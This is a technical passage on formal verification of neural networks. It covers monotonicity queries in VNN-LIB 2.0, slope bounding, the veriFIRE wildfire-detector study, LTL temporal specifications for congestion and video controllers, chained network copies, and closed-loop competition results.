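| on | off | cannot occur unless both inputs are 0.5, where the difference is 0 |

These four cases complete the proof. The last row also shows why the verifier has to track the order. Without the condition c′ ≥ c, the case "on, off" would be possible and the difference would be negative.

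Some tools now do this kind of bookkeeping. PyRAT, which came third in this year's competition, uses zonotopes that express quantities in terms of shared unknowns, so that a part common to two copies can cancel. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT's makers credit these "relational" zonotopes with letting it handle queries about several networks. Boetius and Leue note that general-purpose verifiers don't make specialised techniques unnecessary, and they see their own construction partly as a baseline for measuring such techniques.

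### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

Verifiers usually read two files: the network, in ONNX format, and a query, in the VNN-LIB language. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the older competition format, a query concerns one network with one input and one output. X0, X1 and so on stand for the input values, and Y0, Y1 and so on for the output values. This format can't express a second run, so users had to submit the dual-model as if it were an ordinary network.

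Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to this workaround because a verifier that receives a merged network can't share bounds between the copies, and because the file it checks is not the file that will run. Merging can also introduce mistakes. If a script subtracts the outputs in the wrong order, even a correct verifier will check the wrong property.

Version 2.0 removes the need to merge. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced it in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its mathematical foundations in May 2026. A query can now declare several networks and state that two of them are the same. After a first line that gives the version, a monotonicity query for g on [0, 1] looks like this:

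```
(declare-network g
  (declare-input C real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network g_copy
  (equal-to g)
  (declare-input C2 real [1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))

(assert (>= C[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= C2[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= C[0] C2[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] Y2[0]))
```

The two declarations introduce the runs, with inputs C and C2 and outputs Y and Y2. The first three assertions place both inputs in [0, 1] and order them. The fourth negates the specification by requiring the smaller input to give the larger output. The verifier has to find values for C and C2 that make all four assertions true, or prove that there are none. For g, C = 0.9 and C2 = 1 make them all true, so the specification fails. The query contains no subtraction and no cut between the two ranges, and it refers directly to the network file that will run.

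The `equal-to` line means that both declarations refer to the same file. Roy and colleagues argue that knowing this can make verification far more efficient, because the verifier can reuse a bound derived for one copy on the other. The language only makes this reuse possible, and each verifier still needs a method for it. A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

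The word `real` in the declarations means that the verifier may treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. With a type such as `float32`, the query is instead about the network as it runs, with rounded arithmetic. Version 1.0 had no way to express this choice, so it could be unclear whether a proof applied to exact or rounded arithmetic.

Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of this year's competition came in both the old version and version 2.0, and that most tools could read most of the 2.0 queries. The additional track included 50 monotonicity problems, which exist only in version 2.0, on 31 ACAS Xu networks.

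### Bounding the slope instead

Another approach needs only one copy of the network. If an output never falls as an input rises, its slope with respect to that input, the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i, is never negative. A verifier can try to prove this by computing bounds on the slope over the region.

For a smooth network on a box, the two conditions are equivalent. When only input i rises, from x_i to x′_i, the change in the output is the integral of the slope along the way:

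f(x′) − f(x) = ∫ (∂f/∂x_i) dx_i, taken from x_i to x′_i

The path stays inside the box, so if the slope is at least 0 everywhere in the box, the output doesn't decrease along the path. If the slope is negative at some point, two points close enough to it form a counterexample. For monotonicity in several input variables jointly, the slope with respect to each of them must be at least 0.

A ReLU network is continuous and made up of linear pieces, with no slope at the points where a ReLU switches. It is monotone on a box exactly when none of the pieces that take up part of the box's volume slopes downwards. The slope of g is 0 up to c = 0.5, then 1 up to c = 0.9, and then −1, which violates monotonicity.

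The equivalence can fail if the region is not a box. Suppose X consists of two separate intervals, [0, 1] and [2, 3], and f(c) is c on the first and c − 2 on the second. The slope is 1 throughout X, but the output drops from f(1) = 1 to f(2) = 0 across the gap between the intervals, which the slope check does not cover. For inputs that take only whole-number values, the slope condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For example, a cardinality estimate may dip between 2014 and 2015 but never be lower for a later year than for an earlier one.

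To bound the slope, a verifier can use the chain rule. For a network with one hidden layer,

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_k v_k · σ′(z_k) · w_ki

where w_ki is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, z_k is that unit's weighted sum, v_k is its weight in the output, and σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function. For a ReLU, σ′ is 0 or 1. For tanh, it is 1 − tanh²(z), which lies between 0 and 1. Bound propagation supplies limits on each z_k, these give limits on σ′(z_k), and the sum then gives limits on the slope of the whole network.

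The slope of g is s₁ − 2s₂, where each of s₁ and s₂ is 1 if its ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. On [0, 0.85] the second ReLU is always off, so the slope is 0 or 1. This proves monotonicity there in one step, even though the interval contains 0.5, where separate straight lines for the two copies left a gap. On [0.85, 1] the first ReLU is on and the second may be on or off, so the slope lies between −1 and 1 and the check is inconclusive. On any smaller piece above 0.9, the slope is exactly −1, which refutes the specification.

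The main advantage of checking the slope is that it can stay above 0 by a margin. If a smooth network's slope is at least 0.1 everywhere, a verifier can prove that it is not negative by splitting the input region into small enough pieces, whereas the difference between two copies reaches 0 no matter how steep the network is. Checking the slope should suit Aurora, whose tanh units have a slope everywhere, and would involve 30 inputs rather than 60.

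Bounding the slope also has drawbacks. In a deep network, the slope is a sum of products over many layers, so errors in the bounds multiply. ReLUs cause another problem because their slope jumps. If several switch at the same point, bounds that treat them separately allow combinations of slopes that never occur, and shrinking the piece around that point doesn't help. For example, 2·ReLU(c − 0.5) − ReLU(c − 0.5) equals ReLU(c − 0.5), whose slope is 0 or 1, but separate bounds allow a slope of −1 on every piece around 0.5.

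VNN-LIB 2.0 can't refer to slopes either. Roy and colleagues list derivatives among the extensions that people have proposed. Until then, a user who wants to submit a slope check in the standard format has to build a network that computes the slope, which brings back the problem of checking a different file from the one that runs. (A designer can also restrict the weights so that no slope can be negative, which makes the network monotone by construction.)

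### One line per image: the veriFIRE project

Comparing all ordered pairs of images would make little sense for an image network, since brightening arbitrary pixels has no particular meaning. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower specification for a wildfire detector. The project, a collaboration between the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems, concerns an airborne system with infrared cameras. One network picks out suspicious spots. A second, with about 92,000 parameters, takes two small frames of each spot, an earlier one without a fire and the current one, and outputs a confidence score. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold.

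A stronger fire signal should not lower the detector's score. Let b be the background, which consists of the two frames without a fire, and let t be the fire pattern, which appears only in the current frame. The detector receives b + s·t, where s is the intensity of the fire. The original simulated fire has s = 1, and the specification covers intensities up to s = 2.

Refaeli and colleagues turned this into a query by putting an extra linear layer in front of the detector. The layer's weights are the pattern t and its constants are the background b. Its only input is s, so the enlarged network takes a single number instead of the detector's usual 1,250 pixel values. They then computed the score at s = 1 and used α,β-CROWN to try to prove that no intensity between 1 and 2 gives a lower score.

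They did this for 2,011 backgrounds from real flight recordings, each with its own fire pattern. Every query got a verdict within five minutes:

| Result | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved: no intensity up to 2 scores below the original | 1,134 | 56.4% |
| Counterexample: some stronger fire scores lower | 877 | 43.6% |

A proof means that if the detector raises an alert for the original fire, it will also do so for the same fire on the same background at any intensity up to twice as strong. A counterexample is harder to interpret because any fall in the score counts, however small, and the lower score may still be above the alert threshold. At s = 1 the score equals the limit exactly, so near that point even rounding errors could affect a verdict. The 43.6% therefore does not measure how often stronger fires escape detection. Refaeli and colleagues use the counterexamples to look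 for the backgrounds and patterns that cause problems, and to guide retraining.

This is the anchored version of monotonicity, and it needs only one copy of the detector because the score at s = 1 is a fixed number. Each query is a reachability specification in which X = [1, 2] and Y contains every score at or above the original. Refaeli and colleagues first define the full version, in which any two intensities must give scores in the right order, and then use the anchored one for verification. A detector that scores 0.5 at s = 1, 0.9 at s = 1.5 and 0.6 at s = 2 could pass the anchored version, even though its score falls between 1.5 and 2.

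A score that falls below the original also violates the full version, so at least 877 of the 2,011 lines are not monotone. Some of the 1,134 that passed may not be monotone either. Checking them would require two copies of the detector but only two inputs, an intensity s and an increase d. For each background, this check would cover only one line through the 1,250-dimensional input space, along which a single fire pattern brightens in proportion. A different pattern on the same background would need a separate query.

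## What does a temporal specification ask?

A temporal specification constrains what a neural network and its environment do over a sequence of steps. The two form a *closed loop* because the network's outputs change the environment, so its later inputs depend partly on its earlier outputs. For example, if a congestion controller raises the sending rate too far, the next delay and loss statistics it receives get worse. Reachability and monotonicity specifications, by contrast, cover inputs that someone fixes in advance.

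A temporal specification applies to a *run* of the loop, which is a sequence of states s₁, s₂, s₃, …, each leading to the next. (For the other two types, a run meant a single evaluation of the network.) Aurora's state is the 30-number history it receives as input. At each step the network computes a rate change, f(s_t), the link reacts, and statistics for a new interval replace the oldest ones. A counterexample is a whole run, including the starting state and everything the link did afterwards.

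One starting state can lead to many runs. As Jay and colleagues point out, the next state also depends on what other senders do and on quantities the sender can't observe, such as the link's capacity. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) model this in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* by giving the environment a set of possible next states. The system meets a specification only if every run from every permitted start meets it. The model has no probabilities, so a single run that fails the specification counts as a violation, however rare that run may be.

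### What the user has to supply

For a reachability specification, the user supplies the sets X and Y. A temporal specification needs more, and Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, show what this involves in practice. Their tool, whiRL, checks networks that make repeated decisions, including a version of Aurora that they retrained with ReLUs in place of tanh. Besides the network and the requirement itself, the user has to provide four things:

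- **The initial states.** For Aurora, these are all possible histories, because a controller should cope with any starting point, such as the moment after a competing sender arrives. For Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution of each chunk of a streamed video, they are the states in which the player has downloaded only one chunk, at the default resolution.
- **A model of how outputs change the next input.** Aurora's next history must contain the nine most recent intervals of the current one, each moved along by one place, plus one new interval.
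- **Assumptions about the surroundings.** These limit what the new interval may contain. "Conditions stay good" means that its three statistics always lie in a stated range.
- **A horizon**, the number of steps k that the check covers. Pensieve has a natural one, since every video ends. A connection can last indefinitely, and a proof for all time needs further methods.

A pass in a bounded check covers only runs up to the chosen horizon. For example, whiRL checked the requirement that Aurora eventually slow down if heavy loss persists. It found no violation for horizons up to eight steps but ran out of time at nine and ten, so a longer run might still violate the requirement.

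### Always, eventually and until

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is a standard language for requirements on runs. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, and each one refers to the current step and the steps after it:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| □P ("always") | P holds now and at every later step | The rate never exceeds a fixed cap |
| ◇P ("eventually") | P holds now or at some later step | The rate rises at some point |
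| P U Q ("until") | Q holds now or later, and P holds at every step before that | The rate does not rise until the loss has stopped |
| ○P ("next") | P holds at the next step | The rate falls in the next interval |

"Until" is stricter in LTL than in everyday English, because Q has to happen. If the loss never stops, the third example fails, even though the sender correctly held its rate down throughout. Hosseini and colleagues also define an operator called "release", which doesn't require Q to happen as long as P then holds forever. (It also requires P at the step where Q first happens, so the sender would have to wait one more step before speeding up.)

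Operators can be nested. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) singles out □(P → ◇Q), the *response pattern*, as a very common form. It means that whenever P happens, Q eventually follows. □(good → ◇rise) is too strong for the NN4SysBench requirement that the sender must eventually raise its rate after conditions turn from bad to good, even though the requirement seems to fit the pattern. If conditions are good for one interval and terrible for the rest of the connection, the sender would still have to speed up at some point.

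The requirement should apply only if conditions stay good, which suggests □(□good → ◇rise). This version has a different problem. If conditions stay good from some step onwards, the part in brackets applies at that step and at every later one, so each rise has to be followed by another. A version that requires just one rise per change of conditions is:

□((bad ∧ ○□good) → ○◇rise)

In words, whenever conditions are bad at one step and good at every later step, the rate rises at some later step.

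### Safety and liveness

A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens. Eliyahu and colleagues give an example for links with very small buffers, which drop excess packets instead of queueing them, so delay stays low even when loss is heavy. If the last ten intervals all show near-minimum delay and at least two packets sent for each one acknowledged, the sender must lower its rate. A single state in which it doesn't violates the property, and whiRL found one where the network's output was 0.

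A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the sender eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent. No finite log can show a violation, because the rise might come after the log ends. A violation is an endless run without a rise. A tool can still present one in finite form, as a sequence of states that contains no rise and ends by returning to an earlier state, because the loop can then repeat forever.

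whiRL found such a cycle for Aurora with a horizon of only two steps. It is the fault that Chaudhary and colleagues cite, in which the rate falls to the minimum and stays there. The cycle can close even though the rate falls at every step because the rate itself is not part of the state. The state contains only delay and loss statistics, and these can repeat exactly while the sender gets slower and slower. However, a run can also go on forever without a rise and never repeat a state. Eliyahu and colleagues note that their search can't find violations of that kind.

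Amir and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Eliyahu's, later reported a proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions on every infinite run. They say the earlier tool could not verify this property, although the earlier paper reports a counterexample. The two results can't both be true of the same network and the same formal property, because a cycle without a rise is an infinite run that violates the property. The networks may have differed, since Amir and colleagues describe one hidden layer of 48 units, whereas the original Aurora has two hidden layers. The formal properties may also have differed. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a competing tool, attributes an error in whiRL's Aurora results to an incorrect encoding of the property. A reader therefore can't tell exactly what was proved from the sentence "the rate eventually rises in excellent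 conditions" alone.

Pure liveness is also too weak for most engineering purposes. A sender that waits a year before speeding up still satisfies the requirement that it "eventually" speed up. Adding a deadline fixes this, and a finite run can then violate the requirement. Eliyahu and colleagues call this "bounded liveness" and class it as neither safety nor liveness, because they define a safety violation as a single bad state. Under the broader definition it is a safety property, violated when the deadline passes before the sender speeds up. It also fits their narrower definition if the state includes a counter of the steps since the sender last sped up, because a state is then bad if its counter has reached the limit.

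whiRL checked bounded liveness for Pensieve because a search for cycles would find nothing. Pensieve's state includes the number of chunks still to come, which drops at every step, so no state can repeat. The requirement was that Pensieve not stay at the lowest resolution for k chunks in a row when downloads are fast. For each k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a video, up to 36 seconds long, in which every chunk after the first arrived at the lowest resolution despite good conditions.

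(Engineers often use "safety" more broadly than this. Sogokon and colleagues observe that safety-critical requirements in industry can include deadlines, reaching a target state and the absence of oscillations.)

### The requirement as a formula

Lin and colleagues give formulas for reachability, monotonicity and probabilistic specifications but describe the temporal type only in prose. The decision need not change at once, they write, but the expected behaviour should happen within a finite number of steps. With a horizon of k, this becomes:

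for all s₁ ∈ I and all e₁, …, e_{k−1} ∈ G, there is a step t ≤ k with f(s_t) > 0,

where s_{t+1} = T(s_t, f(s_t), e_t)

I is the set of initial states, and e_t is the link's reaction after step t. G is the set of reactions that count as good, and T computes the next state from the old state, the network's output and the reaction. For Aurora, e_t consists of the new interval's three statistics, and T drops the oldest interval and adds the new one.

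The order of "for all" and "there is" matters. In this formula, the rise may happen at a different step in each run. If "there is a step t ≤ k" came first, the rise would have to happen at the same step for every start and every sequence of reactions, which is a stronger requirement.

A counterexample to the formula is one starting state and one sequence of good reactions for which f(s₁), f(s₂), …, f(s_k) are all zero or negative.

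It is easy to be off by one when translating a requirement into LTL. Hosseini and colleagues number the states of a run from 0, so their "within k steps" covers k + 1 states. They would write a rise by the third decision as a rise "within 2 steps".

### "By step 3" and "at step 3"

Consider a toy controller whose only input is its current rate r, measured as a fraction of the link's capacity. Conditions stay good throughout, so the link's reactions play no part. The controller changes the rate by

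h(r) = 1 − 1.5r

and the next rate is r + h(r), which simplifies to 1 − 0.5r. Suppose the starting rate is anywhere in [0.8, 1]. The first four steps are:

| Step | Rate before the change | Rate change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.8, 1] | [−0.5, −0.2] |
| 2 | [0.5, 0.6] | [0.1, 0.25] |
| 3 | [0.7, 0.75] | [−0.125, −0.05] |
| 4 | [0.625, 0.65] | [0.025, 0.0625] |

The specification "the rate rises by step 3" holds because the rate rises at step 2 in every run. The specification "the rate rises at step 3" fails for every starting value. From 0.8, for example, the rate changes by −0.2, 0.1 and −0.05 over the three steps.

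A rise at step k implies a rise by step k, but not the other way round. Once "by step k" holds, it holds for every larger k, whereas "at step k" can switch back and forth. For h, "at step k" holds at every even step and fails at every odd one, so an engineer who checked only steps 3, 5 and 7 would conclude that this controller never speeds up.

Lin and colleagues' paper uses both readings. Their definition refers to a finite number of steps, which corresponds to "by step k". Their practical test requires the network to raise the rate after k successive steps of good conditions. This corresponds to "at step k", because their chain-model, built from k copies of the network, outputs only the last decision.

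The controller h also passes, but in a way that its designer is unlikely to want. Since h(2/3) = 0, the rate stays at 2/3 once it gets there. From any permitted start, each step moves the rate to the other side of 2/3 and halves its distance from it, so the rate settles near 0.667, below every permitted starting rate. A sender that starts at full capacity ends up a third slower, even in perfect conditions. Just after its first rise, the rate is at most 0.75, which is still below the lowest starting rate.

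Neither a longer horizon nor a requirement of repeated rises would expose this. The rate rises at every second step forever, so h satisfies □◇rise, but each rise is only half as large as the fall before it. The specification constrains the sign of each change, whereas the designer cares about the resulting rate. A better requirement would constrain the rate directly. For example, h fails both r_{k+1} ≥ r₁, which requires the sender to be no slower after k steps than at the start, and ◇□(r ≥ 0.9), which requires the rate to eventually reach at least 90% of capacity and stay there.

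The result also depends on the set of initial states. If the set also includes [0.5, 0.6], runs that start there rise at odd steps, while the others rise at even steps. Every run then rises by step 2, but there is no step at which all of them rise, so the order of "for all" and "there is" in the specification matters. If the initial set is the whole interval [0.5, 1], the specification fails for every horizon, because a sender that starts at exactly 2/3 never changes its rate. Random testing would almost certainly miss this counterexample, since it is the only one in the interval.

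### Assumptions that are too tight

If no run satisfies the assumptions about the surroundings, every controller passes, just as every network meets a reachability specification whose X is empty. Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction. This mistake is easy to make with Aurora. A user checking the change from bad to good conditions might require all ten intervals in the history to be bad at step 1 and good at step 2. No run can do this, because only one interval changes per step. The verifier would then report no counterexample, even for a controller that halved its rate at every step. A correct version requires the history to be entirely bad at step 1 and entirely good at step 11.

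To check whether a pass is vacuous, the user removes the negated requirement from the query and has the verifier search for any run that satisfies the assumptions. If there is none, the pass was vacuous. If there is one, it is worth inspecting, because assumptions can be consistent and still exclude almost every run that occurs in practice.

For example, Eliyahu and colleagues count conditions as excellent only if all ten intervals have no packet loss. Jay and colleagues tested Aurora on a link that drops 1% of packets at random, however slowly the sender transmits. If each interval contains 100 packets, the chance of ten loss-free intervals in a row is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The operator of such a link would learn almost nothing from a proof about excellent conditions, even though the proof is correct and its assumptions are consistent.

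### Assumptions that are too loose

The opposite fault is to admit runs that could never happen. Eliyahu and colleagues do this deliberately when an exact model would be too complicated. Their model of Aurora connects the newest interval to the network's output only through the sending rate, which is not among the 30 inputs, so the link can react in any way within the stated ranges. For example, delay could rise sharply immediately after the sender cuts its rate on an empty link.

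These extra runs, like the unrealistic histories in Aurora's input box, don't invalidate a proof but can produce spurious counterexamples. Aurora's fault in excellent conditions is genuine, because delay will stay minimal and no packets will be lost if a sender keeps slowing down on an uncongested link.

A model that leaves out real runs is worse than one that adds imaginary ones, because the omission can produce a proof that fails in use. A textbook link model, with a fixed capacity and a simple queue, leaves out many real runs. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo et al., 2021) notes that real network paths have revealed many surprises in congestion control that simulations missed.

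Agarwal (2024) describes a compromise, a "jittery" link that can delay packets by any amount up to D seconds. Over a period of T seconds, a link of capacity C can then produce at most C × (T + D) acknowledgements, because some delayed from before the period may arrive during it. With a capacity of 1,000 packets per second and D = 0.05, a sender might receive 150 acknowledgements in a tenth of a second and conclude that the link is 50% faster than it is. The model doesn't need to represent the causes of these delays, such as operating-system scheduling and wireless hardware that sends packets in batches.

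According to Arun, the tool CCAC, which uses a link model with these effects, proved performance properties of some handwritten congestion-control algorithms and found previously unknown problems in others, including the widely used BBR. A similar link model could be combined with a neural controller, but the verifier would have to account for the link's hidden queue and delays as well as the neural network.

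Since no model of the surroundings is exact, a common approach is to state the assumptions in a *contract* of the form "if the surroundings behave in this way, the system will behave in that way." Sogokon and colleagues credit Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia with arguing for this approach in autonomous vehicles. Amir and colleagues' proof about Pensieve shows why the exact terms are needed. In prose, the requirement is that Pensieve should lower the resolution when downloads are slow, and the proof assumes that each four-second chunk takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The formal version is narrower. All eight download times in the history must be equal, so the proof does not apply if downloads alternate between five and nine seconds. The shared download time can vary only in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the player must have exactly four seconds of video in reserve. The conclusion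 is also weaker, since it only rules out the highest resolution.

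## How do chained copies of a network test a temporal specification?

Verifiers analyse a single pass through a network, but a temporal specification with horizon k concerns k passes, each of which affects the next. The usual solution is to join k copies of the network end to end and treat the result as one larger network. The temporal specification then becomes a reachability specification for the larger network, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

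### Building the chain

The toy controller h from the previous section changes the rate by h(r) = 1 − 1.5r, so the next rate is r + h(r). In a two-step chain, the first copy takes the starting rate r₁ and outputs h(r₁). An extra unit adds r₁ and h(r₁) to give r₂, and the second copy takes r₂ and outputs h(r₂). With X = [0.8, 1] and Y = (0, ∞), the reachability specification for this chain means that the rate rises at step 2.

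The next input of h depends only on what h did, but in most applications, part of the next input comes from the environment, such as the delay on a link. The chain makes that part an additional input, which can take any value in the range the user assumes. A proof then covers every reaction of the environment within that range.

Lin and colleagues built such a *chain-model* for Aurora. Their smallest single network has 30 inputs and a depth of 6, meaning its longest path has six operations. The chain-model has 151 inputs and a depth of 40. They don't state k, but these numbers fit five copies. Five histories of 30 values make 150 inputs, and a depth of 40 allows eight operations per copy, six for the network and two for joining it to the next. The remaining input may be the initial sending rate. The number of trained parameters stays at about 600 because all the copies share the same weights.

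Five consecutive histories overlap so much that they cover only 14 different intervals, or 42 numbers, so the query needs conditions that make the shared intervals equal. Without these conditions, the verifier would also consider runs in which past measurements change from one step to the next, which could produce false alarms but not false proofs.

Aurora is also an awkward example because the sending rate is not one of its 30 inputs. Earlier decisions can affect the last one only if the model includes a rule for how the rate influences delay or loss. Without such a rule, the last output depends only on the last history, so a query about a single copy would give the same answer.

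### One output or all of them

The chain-model outputs only the last decision, so it tests whether the rate rises *at* step k. To test whether the rate rises *by* step k, the chain has to keep all k outputs. A counterexample is a run in which every output is zero or negative. If the verifier accepts conditions on only one output, a few extra units can compute the largest of the k outputs, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). If h starts at 0.8, the largest of its first three changes is 0.1, which is positive, so this run satisfies the requirement.

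Eliyahu and colleagues keep every output in whiRL. For a safety property, they search for k states such that the first is a permitted start, each state can follow the one before, and at least one is bad. For a requirement that something good happens within k steps, the last condition becomes "none of them is good". This method is *bounded model checking*, which engineers also use on ordinary hardware and software. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and increasing it as time permits, because each extra copy makes the search require more computation. If one copy has n ReLUs, k copies have up to 2^(kn) on/off patterns.

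### Why bounds loosen along the chain

Bound propagation loses some information in every layer, and a chain has many layers. The loss is especially bad in a closed loop. If a verifier computes an interval for the rate and a separate interval for the change, and then adds them, it gets these results for h:

| Step | Rate: separate bounds | Rate: exact range | Change: separate bounds | Change: exact range |
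|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.8, 1] | [0.8, 1] | [−0.5, −0.2] | [−0.5, −0.2] |
| 2 | [0.3, 0.8] | [0.5, 0.6] | [−0.2, 0.55] | [0.1, 0.25] |
| 3 | [0.1, 1.35] | [0.7, 0.75] | [−1.025, 0.85] | [−0.125, −0.05] |
| 4 | [−0.925, 2.2] | [0.625, 0.65] | [−2.3, 2.3875] | [0.025, 0.0625] |

The actual sending rate rises at step 2, but the bounds on the change include negative values, so the check is inconclusive. By step 4, the bounds allow a negative sending rate.

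The upper limit of 0.8 for the second rate combines the highest starting rate, 1, with the smallest cut, 0.2, but h makes its smallest cut at the lowest starting rate. It cuts high rates more than low ones, which brings different runs closer together, and separate bounds don't capture this. Each step therefore multiplies the width of the bounds on the rate by 2.5, while the exact range halves. By step 10 the bounds are about 763 wide and the exact range is about 0.0004 wide. Controllers generally counteract deviations, so separate bounds can make a stable loop look unstable.

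One remedy is to keep track of the dependence between steps. If the verifier carries formulas in the starting rate r, the second rate is

r + (1 − 1.5r) = 1 − 0.5r

and the second change is 1 − 1.5(1 − 0.5r) = 0.75r − 0.5. For r between 0.8 and 1, this lies between 0.1 and 0.25, which is exact. A real network also has ReLU or tanh units, which the verifier replaces with straight lines, so each copy adds some error. The next copy then starts from a wider range, over which its own lines fit less well.

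Another remedy is to split the set of starting rates. With separate bounds, four equal pieces are enough to prove that h raises the rate at step 2. The same proof takes 94 pieces for step 4 and 2,344 for step 6, because the bounds widen at each step while the rise gets smaller. These counts are for a single input, and the number of pieces grows much faster when several inputs need splitting.

A verifier can also work backwards from the violation. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, alternate forward and backward passes because forward bounds alone become too loose in very deep networks. Simple intervals are enough to show the idea for h:

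1. Suppose the rate does not rise at step 2. Then the second rate is at least 2/3.
2. The first change is at most −0.2, so the starting rate must be at least 0.867.
3. The starting rate is at most 1, so the first change must be at least −0.333. This requires a starting rate of at most 0.889.
4. For starting rates between 0.867 and 0.889, the first change is at most −0.3, so the second rate is at most 0.589.

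This contradicts the first line, so no counterexample exists. The proof needs no splitting and no formulas that link the steps.

### Pendulums, congestion control and job scheduling

An early attempt to verify a whole loop was Maganti's student project at Imperial College London, *Verification of feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. It defined a *network system* as a neural network, called the agent, and a function that describes how the environment responds. Two earlier ideas had failed because merging neural networks did not fit the planned algorithm, and using one network for the agent and another for the environment made the structure too complicated.

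Maganti's method encloses the set of possible states at each step with linear constraints and checks LTL formulas against these sets, instead of querying a long chain. Maganti tested it on a balancing pendulum, with stability as the property. Basic limits on the states were too loose to give useful results without additional constraints. Maganti worked out how to compute the additional constraints in full only for two-dimensional states and did not implement the complete LTL algorithm, so the project is best seen as a proof of concept.

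whiRL applied the chain to networks from published systems. Two of the results in the previous section show how unevenly it performs. Eliyahu and colleagues found a violation for the video controller Pensieve even with eight steps, but their check of Aurora under heavy loss ran out of time at nine.

Pensieve's requirement was false, so a single bad run ended the search. For Aurora under heavy loss, the verifier had to rule out every possible bad run. The size of the chain doesn't explain the difference between the two results. Eliyahu and colleagues list 48 units for Aurora and 384 for Pensieve. If the retrained versions had the same sizes, eight copies of Pensieve contained about 3,000 units, while the Aurora search that ran out of time involved about 430.

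Wu and colleagues studied Decima, a network that decides which stage of which job a computing cluster should run next. Each job is a graph of stages, some of which must wait for others. Decima passes information along these graphs, scores every available stage and picks the one with the highest score. Even one decision requires a computation more than 100 layers deep.

Each decision also changes the graphs that Decima receives next, so the inputs to later copies depend on the decisions of earlier ones. Wu and colleagues' tool, vegas, therefore explores a tree of possible decision sequences. At each step it finds every stage that could get the highest score for some permitted input, and follows each one. It abandons a branch as soon as no forbidden sequence begins with the decisions made so far. The property holds if no branch completes a forbidden sequence. With K choices at each of R steps,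 there are up to K^R sequences, so five choices over six steps could give 15,625 sequences.

To preserve the dependence between steps, vegas has to include the conditions behind every earlier decision in the sequence. It can instead analyse only the current decision, which is faster, but the tree may then contain sequences that can never happen. When only a few jobs have changed since the last step, vegas reuses the encoding of the others, which saves work without losing precision.

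The main property was *strategy-proofness*, meaning users can't get their jobs scheduled earlier by overstating what they need. The single-step version starts from a particular set of jobs, lets one user exaggerate the duration and number of tasks by up to a fixed factor, and requires that Decima not switch to that user's job. Checking several steps matters because an exaggerated job could leave the next decision unchanged but affect a later one. Wu and colleagues proved that Decima is strategy-proof in many cases but not all, and suggested that its training may need to change. Each proof covers one set of jobs, so proving every case tested would not have shown that Decima is strategy-proof in general.

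### Chains that verifiers could not load

A chain stored in a single network file needs extra operations to split the inputs and reassemble them for each copy, and a verifier must support all of these operations. In 2024 tests by Lin and colleagues, α,β-CROWN could process the chained models for Aurora but not those for job scheduling and video streaming. Those models use *scatter*, an operation that writes values into chosen positions in an array, which α,β-CROWN did not support.

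Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving, could not process even Aurora's chain-models because it lacked several operations, including array slicing. Yet whiRL, which uses Marabou, had checked eight steps of Aurora three years earlier. It passes the links between the copies to Marabou as conditions on their inputs and outputs, which don't require array operations. The failures in 2024 were therefore probably due to the file format rather than the verification problem itself. VNN-LIB 2.0 queries can declare several copies of a network and state conditions that link them, so they should avoid some of these failures.

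### When the surroundings obey physics

whiRL describes how one state follows another with linear conditions, possibly different ones for different cases, because most network verifiers accept nothing else. Physical systems rarely fit this. One standard test is a pendulum that a network tries to hold upright by applying a torque T. With θ for its angle from the vertical, its motion follows

θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T

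The sine is not linear, so a verifier has to enclose it, much as it encloses a tanh unit. For starting angles between 1 and 1.175 radians, two parallel lines about 0.0034 apart enclose it. The gap between the lines grows roughly with the square of the range's width. Loose bounds at one step therefore make the enclosure looser at the next, which loosens the bounds further.

Time is a second difficulty. The network reads the angle and speed every 0.05 seconds and holds the torque constant in between, but the pendulum keeps moving. A requirement such as "the angle never exceeds 1" also applies between readings. Some tools handle this with *Taylor models*, which describe the motion by a polynomial plus an interval that is certain to contain the error. Others replace continuous motion with jumps. The simplest way, *forward Euler*, takes the current rate of change and assumes that it stays constant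 until the next step:

x_{t+1} = x_t + (rate of change at x_t) × (length of the step)

This turns the loop back into a chain, with a copy of the network and the equations for each step. It also replaces the original system with a slightly different one, so a proof applies only to the replacement.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's competition for tools that verify physical systems with neural controllers. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, tackled a set of 12 benchmarks, though not every tool attempted every one. The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand units. These are some of the results:

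| System | Horizon | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s, 50 steps | Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it |
| Simple car model | 10 s, 50 steps | Reach a small target region | Three tools proved it |
| Single pendulum | 1 s, 20 steps | Keep the angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s onwards | Three tools proved it; immrax refuted its own version |
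| Aeroplane | 2 s, 20 steps | Keep sideways position and angles within limits | Three tools refuted it |
| Quadrotor | 5 s, 50 steps | Reach a given height and stay there | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it; JuliaReach could not |
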